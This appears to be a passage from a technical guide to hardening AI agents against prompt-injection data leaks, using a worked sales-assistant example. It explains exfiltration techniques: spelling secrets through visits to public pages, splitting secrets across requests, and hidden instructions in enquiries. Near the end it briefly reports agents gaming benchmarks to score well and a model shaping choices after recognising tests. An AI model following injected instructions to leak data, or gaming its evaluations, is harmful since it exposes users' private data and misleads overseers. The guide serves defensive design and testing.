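If code in the sandbox needs no outside services, the team can switch off all network access, including DNS. If the code needs one service, the team can install a resolver (the program that answers DNS queries) that resolves only that service's name and refuses all other queries without forwarding them. VPC mode supports such rules, but customers have to set them up themselves. Agents that install software packages as they work are harder to isolate, and a team may have to prepare the packages in advance.

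### Fetching only addresses that are already public

An agent that researches topics on the web can't work from a short list of permitted sites. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a rule for ChatGPT based on the exact address instead of the site's reputation. OpenAI's crawler, a program that records public web pages much as a search engine does, has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before the agent automatically loads an address, code checks whether the crawler has already recorded that exact address.

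If the web address is already known to exist independently of the conversation, the page loads. Otherwise, the system either directs the agent to another website or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. The reasoning is that an address that existed before the conversation, independently of it, is unlikely to contain the user's private data. An address with a customer's phone number added to the end would almost certainly fail the check.

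OpenAI gives two reasons for preferring this check to a list of trusted sites. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, a weakness much like the one in Copilot's allowlists. Strict lists also cause frequent false alarms because people visit so many different sites. OpenAI says the check protects only against data leaking through the web address itself. A page that passes can still contain false information or malicious instructions.

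In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger calls the check a significant improvement but objects that an agent can still leak information through its choice of public addresses. Suppose an attacker's website has 36 pages that the crawler has already recorded. An injected instruction can assign one page to each letter and digit, then have the agent spell out a secret by visiting the page for each character in turn. Every address passes the check and none contains private data, but the attacker can read the secret from the order of visits in the site's logs. Rehberger first described the method in 2023, and OpenAI acknowledges it in its technical paper on the defence.

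The ZombieAgent attack used a similar method against an earlier restriction in ChatGPT. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* explains that the attacker supplied a set of addresses that differed only in their final letter or digit. OpenAI's developers had not restricted adding one character to an address, so the agent could leak data letter by letter. OpenAI responded by restricting which links from emails ChatGPT may open. One way for a link to qualify is to appear in a well-known public index.

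That response blocks pages an attacker has just created, but only until a crawler records them. It doesn't block a site with an ordinary archive of old posts, which Rehberger suggests would be enough to leak data.

He also warns that a good check protects only the features that use it. After OpenAI introduced its first URL safeguard in December 2023, he found that the company's macOS and iOS apps lacked it. Developers can lower this risk by sending all outgoing requests through one component, so new features have no other way to reach the internet.

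### The leakage budget

Simple arithmetic shows how much data this method can leak. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An agent that chooses one of $N$ addresses can convey at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so $R$ requests can convey

$$B = R \log_2 N$$

bits. With 36 addresses, each request carries 5.2 bits. A random 16-digit number contains $16 \log_2 10$, or about 53 bits, so an attacker needs at least 11 requests to receive it. With 1,024 addresses, each request carries 10 bits and six requests are enough.

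| Secret | Bits | Requests with 36 addresses | Requests with 1,024 addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a company is a customer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Six-digit login code | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Random 16-digit number | 53 | 11 | 6 |
| Random 128-bit key | 128 | 25 | 13 |

Without the public-address check, an agent could write the secret into a web address. An address with 200 characters of the attacker's choice, each from a set of 64, would carry 1,200 bits in one request. The check reduces this to 5 to 10 bits in these examples. That makes stealing a customer table impractical, but an attacker could still steal a login code.

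A cap on requests limits the total amount of data an agent can leak. If an application allows five automatic fetches per conversation and the agent can choose from 36 addresses, it can leak at most 26 bits, enough for seven digits of a 16-digit payment-card number. With 1,024 addresses, it can leak up to 50 bits, enough for 15 digits. The last digit of a card number is calculated from the other 15, so in that case the cap would not protect the number.

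A cap on requests may stop an agent from leaking a whole secret but still let out enough for an attacker to guess the rest. Three requests, each to one of 36 addresses, can distinguish 46,656 cases. That narrows a six-digit login code from a million possibilities to about 21, and an attacker who can try several codes might then find the right one. Caps still protect long random keys well, but short secrets need to stay out of the agent's context.

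The cap also has to apply across conversations. In SalesBleed, the malicious enquiry stayed in the database, and Antipov points out that each new request involving it gave the instructions another chance to work. A limit of five fetches per conversation would reset each time, so the attacker could collect a different part of an unchanging secret, such as a key, in each conversation. A daily limit for the whole application would slow this down, but it might block legitimate research late in the day.

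Rehberger suggests two ways to stop the agent from requesting the same full address twice in a session. The application can keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and reuse it, or it can refuse repeat visits. Either would disrupt the simple method, because most secrets contain some character more than once.

Neither lowers the theoretical limit by much. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ ways to visit 11 of 36 pages in order without repeating one, more than the $10^{16}$ possible 16-digit numbers, so a more efficient code could still send the number in 11 requests. If the requests also arrived in an unpredictable order, the attacker would learn only which pages the agent had visited. That gives at most one bit per page, or 36 bits. A 16-digit number needs 54 bits, so an attacker would need 54 pages to receive it this way.

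These figures describe the best an attacker could do by choosing which addresses the agent visits. In practice, an attacker may do worse, because the model can make mistakes when it converts a secret into a series of visits, or better, because the timing of requests can carry extra information that the formula leaves out. The budget is most useful for comparing designs and for finding secrets so short that no reasonable cap would protect them.

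### Stricter settings and what they cost

Some vendors let customers trade features for tighter control. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people at unusually high risk of attack. At launch, it limited web browsing to cached pages, so browsing sent no live requests outside OpenAI's network. It also turned off some features completely.

An agent that reads only stored copies of web pages can't leak data through browsing, because the attacker's server never receives a visit. The user loses access to anything the stored copies don't include, such as a current price or a page published this morning. This setting suits someone who works with confidential documents and seldom needs live information.

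Agentforce Coworker, the Salesforce assistant mentioned above, redacts addresses by default. An administrator has to list outside sources such as Google Drive before the assistant can fully use them, so each connection widens the list. Glean's workplace assistant can be set to handle untrusted addresses in one of two ways. It can return the answer unchanged and log the address for review, or it can remove addresses it rates as medium severity or higher. Only removal is an egress control, because with logging the data may have left before anyone reads the log. Removal still leaves lower-rated addresses visible.

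According to The Decoder, Zenity has observed that vendors often relax hard restrictions because the restrictions also limit what a product can do. Buyers should therefore recheck these settings after each major update. The choice is easier for developers of a narrow application than for vendors of a general assistant. The sales assistant, for example, can still answer enquiries about orders without any web browsing.

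### Asking a person to confirm

Code can also pause an action until a person approves it. In August 2025, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* that Agentforce would require confirmation for actions such as cancelling an order, resetting a password and adding a comment to a customer's case. Salesforce described this as a measure against prompt injection for all of Agentforce's standard actions. It warned customers that agents would ask for confirmation more often.

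A year later, SalesBleed exposed an action without this protection. Agentforce could reply to a Slack thread without approval and without clearly showing who had started the message. An outsider's enquiry could make a trusted company assistant post a phishing message to employees. Salesforce has since made confirmation the default for risky Slack actions. A rule that covers "all standard actions" needs to be tested with every one, including those added later or supplied with another product.

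The confirmation also has to come before the data leaves. Antipov mentions a flaw in the coding tool Kiro, found in September 2026, that could send working data to an attacker's server before the user approved it. Some chat programs may cause the same problem by fetching a link to show it in the approval window.

OpenAI argues against strict site lists partly because frequent warnings can train users to click through without thinking. It gives no figures for how often this happens, but the sales assistant example shows why it is likely. If the assistant sends 40 emails a day, a salesperson who approves each one will see about 10,000 prompts in a year of 250 working days. Perhaps one of them is an attack, but after years of correct emails, the salesperson will have learned to assume that pressing "approve" is safe.

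Confirmation works better for rare actions with an obvious right answer. The sales assistant's code could send routine replies without confirmation and stop only when a message includes an attachment or goes to a customer whose address changed that week. The confirmation prompt should state the reason, so the salesperson knows what to check.

A reviewer who approves each request can still miss some leaks. If the agent spells out a secret through the sequence of public pages it visits, each prompt would show an ordinary address with no private data in it, and the reviewer would have to notice a pattern across a dozen approvals. Capping the number of requests or removing the browsing tool handles this better than a person can.

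### The sales assistant's last three pairs

The team can now apply these controls to the three pairs that remained after it limited what the assistant reads.

| Pair | Control | What the company gives up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records to web fetch | Remove the tool | The assistant can't look up an enquirer's website | Closed |
| Customer records to reply | Show plain text, with no images or clickable links | Salespeople copy addresses by hand | Only the salesperson receives the data |
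| Customer records to email | Fix every recipient field in code and send plain text | Customers must keep their address on file up to date | Narrowed, but open |

Removing the web tool is better than restricting it, since none of the assistant's tasks depends on it. The team should delete it from the tools the program sends to the model and block outgoing web requests from the server, except those to services the application uses. A salesperson who wants to know more about an enquirer can open the company's website in a browser.

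The reply still contains customer data because the salesperson needs it. Displaying the reply as plain text prevents the display from sending that data elsewhere, as long as nothing converts web addresses back into links or previews.

Email can't be closed in the same way because the assistant's job is to write to people outside the company. Caps designed for web requests don't help, since a 1,000-character message can carry thousands of bits. The recipient rule doesn't control what the message contains.

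Suppose the second customer's order is still in the context when the assistant reaches the ninth enquiry, in which a stranger asks for list prices and has hidden an instruction to include details of earlier orders. If the assistant follows that instruction, its reply will contain another customer's order. The email will still pass every check on its destination, because the stranger is the correct recipient of a reply about list prices.

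## Keeping untrusted text from steering the agent

The hidden instruction in the ninth enquiry gets past every destination check because the assistant reads a stranger's text while another customer's order is in its context. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named this kind of design the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read private data, takes in content an attacker may have written, and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into sending the data out, so the design rule is to leave out at least one.

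Willison lists 14 such cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q and Slack. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. But when people connect their own tools through MCP, no vendor checks the combination. A single server can supply all three parts. GitHub's official MCP server, for example, could read public issues that anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read.

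### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the same idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

A session ends when the agent restarts with an empty context. An agent that needs all three properties within one session should not run on its own and needs human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

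The main difference from the trifecta is the phrase "changes state". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition because the trifecta covers only data theft, and an injected instruction can also cause an agent to delete files or make payments. A later comment under Willison's user name, simonw (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, qualified the praise by noting that Meta's diagram marks the pairing of A and C as safe, although an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without private data. For data leaks alone, the two rules give nearly the same advice.

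But many useful agents need all three. The sales assistant, for example, reads strangers' enquiries, looks up customers and sends email. Meta concedes that some uses people want will not fit, such as a background process where stopping for human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

The rule is less strict than it sounds, because Meta treats tightly limiting a property as equivalent to removing it. In Meta's example of an email assistant, one permitted design still sends email, but only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change configuration during a session, for instance by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

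On this reading, the sales assistant can comply most of the time, since it needs no customer records to answer a stranger and can write only to the address on file when it answers a customer. It breaks the rule only because it handles all the morning's enquiries in one context.

### Marking text as data

The simplest defences change only the prompt. A developer can put markers around each tool result and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. They can also repeat the user's request after every result, or add a standing rule that the assistant must never follow instructions found in an enquiry.

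These measures make attacks less likely to succeed because they give the model more evidence about which text is data. Other text in the context, including the attacker's wording, can still outweigh that evidence. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, a user-like style had more influence on the model than the tag that identified the text as tool output. Shukla and colleagues add that defensive prompts are fragile when an input differs from what the developer anticipated.

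Some teams put a classifier in front of the agent to block malicious inputs. OpenAI reports that such filters usually miss well-developed attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

A defence's high success rate can also be misleading. Suppose a prompt stops 95% of independent attempts. An attacker who makes 14 attempts through the free enquiry form has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures. Willison describes a study in which researchers adapted their attacks and got past 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

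Prompt measures are still worth using because they take almost no effort to add and also reduce accidental leaks, as the privacy instruction did in AgentDAM. But a team should not rely on them to prevent leaks when deciding what the agent may access.

### Rules on tool calls

Code can enforce a rule that the model cannot override. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a small policy language for writing such rules. Each rule names a tool, says whether to allow or forbid it, and sets conditions on its arguments. A program checks every call against the rules, applies "forbid" rules first, and blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, it normally returns an error message to the agent, which can then continue with the rest of the task.

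The right rules depend on the task, so a language model writes them from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. In one example, the user asks the agent to do the jobs listed in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes allowing three more tools.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the Slack rule to that one recipient.
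4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model, it proposes allowing the email tool.

Before any change takes effect, a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can hold, compares the new policy with the old one. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only when

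$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Any other change needs approval, so the changes in steps 2 and 4 would wait, while the one in step 3 would go through. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, meaning that the agent's permissions can only shrink unless someone approves an expansion.

Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted instructions. On a second benchmark, ASB, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without it.

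For these results, Shi and colleagues set the system to approve every expansion automatically, as a careless user might. The low rates therefore reflect the rules the model wrote rather than the solver's guarantee. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone, with no updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few updates to check.

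*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that automatic updates depend on a model recognising malicious text in tool results. The second objection applies fully when updates are approved automatically. With a reviewer, the remaining risks are that an update is approved carelessly or that the first policy is already too broad. A vague request such as "answer this morning's enquiries" can lead to a broad policy.

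Progent also cannot stop an attack that uses only calls the task needs. Its Slack rule fixes the recipient but accepts any message. A similar rule for the sales assistant would let it email a stranger another customer's order, as long as the stranger was the expected recipient. The program can block that email only if it tracks where the contents came from.

### A planner that never reads the enquiry

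Dividing the work between two models is one way to control what untrusted text can influence. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a privileged model that has the tools and reads only trusted text, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary code, called the controller, passes work between them.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the answer as VAR2, and returns only the name VAR2 to the privileged model. When the privileged model requests that VAR2 be displayed, the controller shows the text to the user. An instruction in the email can distort the summary, but it never reaches the model that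 can call tools.

The privileged model may receive the quarantined model's answer directly if code can check that the answer comes from a fixed list. For the sales assistant, the quarantined model could classify an enquiry as "list prices", "order status", "new quote" or "other". A hidden instruction might cause the wrong choice, but it could not add a fifth option or pass its own text to the privileged model. A free-text field would let such text through, even if the developer named it "order type".

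Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes applications more complicated and worse to use, and one programming mistake can let untrusted text through. Other designs make a similar tradeoff. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers whose patterns all deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. A narrow application like the sales assistant loses little from this restriction.

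The pattern also has a gap that Willison missed. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, but an instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows the user's plan but sends the document to the attacker.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, closes this gap by recording where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting:

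1. The privileged model reads only the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends a reminder to it.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and attaches tags to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities, as recording a value's sources and who may read it.
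3. The tags spread. The address came from the email, so it carries the email's tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is itself a Python function. Fetching email is always allowed. Sending email requires a trusted recipient.
5. If the address is one the user has already marked as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter asks the user, who can release the message by approving it.

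The privileged model wrote the reminder's subject and body into the program before the email was fetched. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) rebuilds this kind of planner in a formal language and finds that an injected instruction cannot change the subject or the body. The recipient still tests as untrusted, because the quarantined model extracted it from the email.

The design has a second privacy benefit. A small model on the user's own computer can extract the address, because that is easier than writing a program. The company that hosts the larger model then sees the request but not the email.

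CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is far more secure there than marking text, repeating the request or filtering the list of tools, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. Other researchers report a larger drop for this family of systems, of up to 30% on the same benchmark.

The developers also said that prompt injection was still not solved. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and frequent approval requests cause the same fatigue as other confirmation prompts. Willison, who has spent two decades in application security, is nervous about any design that requires end users to think about security policies.

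### FIDES

CaMeL fixes its plan before it reads any data, so it works poorly when the next step depends on what the data contains. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft. FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time, and labels everything that passes through it.

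Each label has an integrity part, which is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and a confidentiality part, which is the set of people who may read the data. For example, an email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients. Tools label either the whole result they return or its individual fields. The user's request and the developer's instructions start as trusted and public.

When the model produces something from several inputs, the labels combine:

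$$(i_1, R_1) \sqcup (i_2, R_2) = (i_1 \sqcup i_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2)$$

A result is untrusted if any of its inputs was untrusted, and only people who could read every input may read it. This rule is stricter than the category labels on the sales assistant's map, which mark a text as containing personal data but don't identify whose data it is.

With this rule alone, a single untrusted email would make everything the agent wrote afterwards untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables, as in Willison's design. The model receives the variable's name and can pass it to a tool without reading the contents. It can also open the variable, but then the whole context takes on that variable's label and the agent loses access to some tools.

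Before each call, FIDES checks one or both of these policies:

- **Trusted action:** a trusted context must have produced the call, along with any arguments that matter, such as the recipient of a message.
- **Permitted flow:** everyone who will receive the data must be among its permitted readers.

The permitted-flow rule limits what an injection can achieve but does not prevent the injection itself. An agent that follows injected instructions can still send a message, but only to people who are allowed to read its contents.

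FIDES releases information from untrusted data through narrow data types. To find out whether an email asks for a meeting, the planner has a quarantined model answer yes or no, and reads only that answer. The policy can accept the answer because it carries at most one bit. A free-text answer would have no such limit, so the policy would not treat it as trusted. A second query extracts the date and the guests into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

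Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks and the number of injections that succeeded in separate runs with attacks.

| Agent | Policy checks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | On | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
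| FIDES | Off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES | On | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The checks provide the security, since 21 attacks got through FIDES without them. The variables recover some of the tasks lost to the checks. With checks on, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four environments, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with labels and 84% for the unprotected agent.

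The zeros mean that no attack broke the policy. They leave out cases that Costa and colleagues inspected and judged not to be real successes. AgentDojo's own scoring still counted three attacks as successful against FIDES and 20 against the ordinary agent with checks on. Some of these were calls that the policy had blocked. Others were actions it permitted, such as a Slack message that contained no link and broke no confidentiality rule.

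The labels were also unusually good, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company labelling its own data has no list of the fields that attacks will use.

The policy was meant to stop many of the lost tasks. In the banking tests, several users asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to schedule a payment. Reading the file made the context untrusted, so FIDES blocked the payment. Other failures came from GPT-4o mixing up variable names or opening data it did not need. A stronger model, o1, raised completion in the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

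### Recovering the lost tasks

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons exaggerate how much protection reduces an agent's performance. The unprotected agent is scored as if it could act without asking anyone, but many real products require approval for anything beyond reading. A fairer test counts how many tasks each agent completes without human help when every risky action must either pass a policy check or get a person's approval.

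Prudentia is an improved version of FIDES. Its model has access to the policies and the current label, and must justify opening a variable before doing so. It can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

| Agent, using o3-mini | AgentDojo tasks completed without human help |
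|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every risky action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

On this measure, labels increase what the ordinary agent can do alone by about half, and FIDES, which adds variables, roughly doubles it. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% versus 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals.

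Kolluri and colleagues also ran a web-browsing benchmark called WASP. Attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 15 to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the website, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia asked for no approvals and generally completed more tasks, perhaps because the planted instructions never reached its planner. The tasks were easy to protect, though, because the agent didn't need to read what strangers had written to post a comment or upvote a post.

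Some tasks can't be done under any strict separation of instructions from untrusted data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the untrusted data itself specifies the steps to take. If a user wants an agent to follow a set-up guide on somebody's website, the agent has to take instructions from a stranger. It must then either get human approval or decline the task.

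Other work checks the agent's plan earlier, before it runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents TACIT, in which the agent writes its plan in the programming language Scala. The compiler rejects any function that handles classified data and could also print it, write it to a file or send it over a network. The agent can use the full language, whereas CaMeL allows only a subset of Python and needs its own interpreter. CaMeLoT also adds checks on a CaMeL plan before it runs.

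### What the guarantee covers

An information-flow system guarantees that no tool call that breaks the policy will run, whatever the attacker writes. This is a much stronger claim than a low attack success rate, which depends on which attacks were tried. The guarantee holds only if the labels are right, the policy matches what the company wants, and the tools and the planner's instructions are trustworthy. It does not cover a malicious MCP server that hides instructions in a tool's description, because both CaMeL and FIDES treat those descriptions as trusted.

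**Labels can be wrong.** If the sales assistant's developers mark customer records as trusted, but customers can edit their own delivery notes, the system will treat an instruction hidden in a note as trusted. The same happens if a salesperson pastes an enquiry into the chat, because the system trusts whatever its user types. Labels that specify who may read the data can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. They also mention relabelling a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it, but warn against relying too much on this, since the guarantee would then depend on the classifier.

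FIDES lets some tools send data if the call either comes from a trusted context or satisfies permitted flow, meaning that every recipient is allowed to read the data. A call from a trusted context can therefore send data to someone who isn't allowed to read it, on the assumption that the user intended this. That is too broad for customer data, because the planner can make mistakes even in a trusted context. If it confuses two customers with similar names, it can send one of them the other's quote, since both addresses are in the company's records. Requiring permitted flow for every email that contains customer data prevents this.

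**Information in the choice of action.** FIDES enforces a property called explicit secrecy. Take two databases, $d_1$ and $d_2$, that match in everything public and differ only in their secrets, written $d_1 =_L d_2$. Let $g$ be the combined effect of the calls the agent made. The property requires

$$g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

The same calls would have produced the same public results whatever the secrets were, but the agent might have made different calls if the secrets had been different. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the assistant email its price list once if a certain firm is a customer and twice if it is not. Each email contains only public prices, but the number of emails reveals whether the firm is a customer. The leakage budget for web addresses applies here too, since each choice between two actions can leak one bit.

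Costa and colleagues rejected a stronger property that would cover such choices but would in effect ban every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags values according to the choices that led to them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses machine-checked proofs to confirm that tags following only the data are not enough for every plan. It does not model the strict mode, so it does not show whether that mode closes the gap.

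The same proofs show that a refusal can leak private data if an attacker sees the arguments of the refused request. In the design the proofs cover, seeing only which tool was refused is harmless. The sales assistant should therefore show refusals to the salesperson and never mention them in a reply to the enquirer.

A hidden instruction can still make a quarantined model write an empty or misleading summary. FIDES can forbid untrusted text in a tool call's arguments, but an assistant that summarises other people's emails has to accept such text.

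Every rule strict enough to stop an attack will also block some legitimate requests, so the policy's author has to decide which blocked requests a person should review.

### The ninth enquiry

The sales assistant's developers can now give its email tool a rule based on labels. If anyone may read the body, the email can go to any address. Otherwise, the recipient must come from the company's own records and be one of the body's permitted readers.

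Suppose the assistant still handles all enquiries in one context, and the hidden instruction in the ninth enquiry makes it add another customer's order to the list prices.

| Step | Value | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier lookup | Second customer's order | Yes | Sales team, second customer |
| Program reads the form | Ninth enquiry and typed address | No | Sales team, the stranger |
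| Program fetches prices | Price list | Yes | Anyone |
| Model writes the reply | Email body | No | Sales team |
| Program fills in the recipient | Typed address | No | Sales team, the stranger |

Only the sales team may read all three inputs, so nobody else may read the email body. The tool then checks the recipient's address and refuses the call before any data leaves, because the address came from the web form, which is untrusted. The tool does not need to recognise the hidden instruction or find the order in the email.

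The rule would also block the reply to an innocent tenth enquiry that asked only for list prices, because the second customer's order would still be in the context. Handling each enquiry separately fixes this. A quarantined model reads the enquiry and returns one of the four fixed categories. If the category is "list prices", the program puts the price list into a standard letter. The body contains nothing private, so the tool can send it to the typed address. Even if the model follows the hidden instruction, it has no order to copy and no way to add a sentence to the letter. The drawback is that the reply loses the personal tone of one written for that enquirer.

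Even with separate contexts, the tool will refuse some legitimate requests. For example, a customer logs in and uses the form to ask that the May invoice be sent to the firm's new accountant, whose address the customer types. The customer has the right to share the invoice, but the tool refuses because the body is private and the recipient came from the form, as in the attack.

Customers paste in text from other people, such as a supplier's email, so if the developers marked everything that logged-in customers write as trusted, any instruction in that text would become trusted too. Endorsing the whole enquiry has the same problem. Kolluri and colleagues left blanket release of private data out of Prudentia for a related reason: whether it is appropriate depends on the situation, so a person should approve the individual call.

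For the sales assistant, the approval screen should show the invoice, the accountant's address and the fact that the address came from the web form. The salesperson can phone the customer on the number already on file before approving. If such requests are common, the company could let customers add a billing contact on an account page. The address would then be in the company's records, and later invoices could go out without approval.

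## Testing whether the hardening works

The sales assistant's controls are still only a design, and the running program may not match it. Amazon's sandbox let DNS queries out although its documentation described complete isolation, and Rovo still had its page-fetching tool after administrators switched off web search. Testing the finished application can show whether private data still gets out and whether the assistant still does its job.

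### The test procedure

A canary is a unique fake secret that testers plant in the data, so any copy of it outside the application proves a leak. The test uses a copy of the application filled with invented data:

1. Plant different canaries in every source.
2. Record everything that reaches each sink, including all network traffic.
3. Run legitimate tasks without an attack.
4. Run the same tasks with attacks in every input that outsiders can write to.
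5. Repeat every run, because a model can respond differently to the same text.
6. Save each attack, and replay the whole collection after every change.

In the sales assistant, each invented customer has a phone number and an order that appear nowhere else. If either turns up in an email, the testers know whose record leaked and to whom. The broker holds a fake API key, and the pricing tool has an odd discount limit, such as 13.7%. Each run needs new canaries so that a leaked copy can be traced to its run. Recording has to continue after the last reply because some leaks are delayed. In Cato's tests of Copilot, saved files sent data out up to eight minutes after the conversation ended.

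Searching for the exact canary misses copies that the model has reworded, encoded or split. Testers can plant a distinctive fact, such as a payment that arrived 17 days late because a warehouse flooded, and search for each detail. They should also decode common encodings and join successive requests to the same destination before searching.

Each sink needs its own recorder. A test mail server can catch every message, a proxy can log web requests, and a DNS server the team controls can log lookups for its domain. Testers have to open replies in a real browser or chat app, because a script that only reads the text will not load an image or trigger a link preview.

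The agent must not have access to the recorders or scoring code. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) reports that agents have exploited weaknesses in benchmarks to get near-perfect scores without doing the intended tasks.

Attackers don't know what else will be in the context when the agent reads their text. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test that accounts for this by trying each attack on many different conversation histories. For the sales assistant, testers can place the same malicious enquiry first, fifth and last in the morning's queue, with different customers' enquiries around it.

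The test data should also look ordinary, because a model that recognises a staged attack might resist it more than a real one. An obviously fake attacker address, for example, could make the results look too good. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. Those audits examined the model's general behaviour, not its resistance to injection.

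### Why testers should not rely on the reply

Checking only the agent's answers can miss nearly all leaks, though it is the easiest way to look for them. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that summarised web pages. Each page contained an instruction to send out a fake secret in a web request, and the program put the page's text into the agent's context next to that secret. The researchers varied where the instruction appeared, whether the link led straight to the page or through redirects, and whether the secret went out whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

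The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88% (the abstract gives 89%). It never did so in 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer was a harmless summary, so a tester who read only the answers would have missed about 400 leaks.

Splitting the secret also made the leak harder to see in the traffic. The share of runs whose first request contained recognisable sensitive data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%, but the agent still contacted the attacker's server in 77% of the runs with a split secret.

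The 73% figure is uncertain. By the paper's definition, the share of runs with sensitive data in the first three requests can't be lower than the share with it in the first request alone, yet the reported figure for three requests is lower, at 15.8%. Either at least one of the two numbers is wrong or the researchers measured something other than what they defined. They also don't report how often all four pieces arrived. The results support joining requests together before searching them, but they don't show how much data splitting hides.

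Lan and colleagues then tested several controls on the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Control | Agent tried to send data | Data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Markers around web content | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and markers | 57% | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
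| Filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist result is the most convincing, because the agent tried to send data in every run and code blocked it each time. The filter for random-looking strings had nothing to block, so its 0% result doesn't show that it works. The filter for suspicious addresses rejected any path containing the word "collect", which appears in the paper's example attack, but a real attacker would choose a different word.

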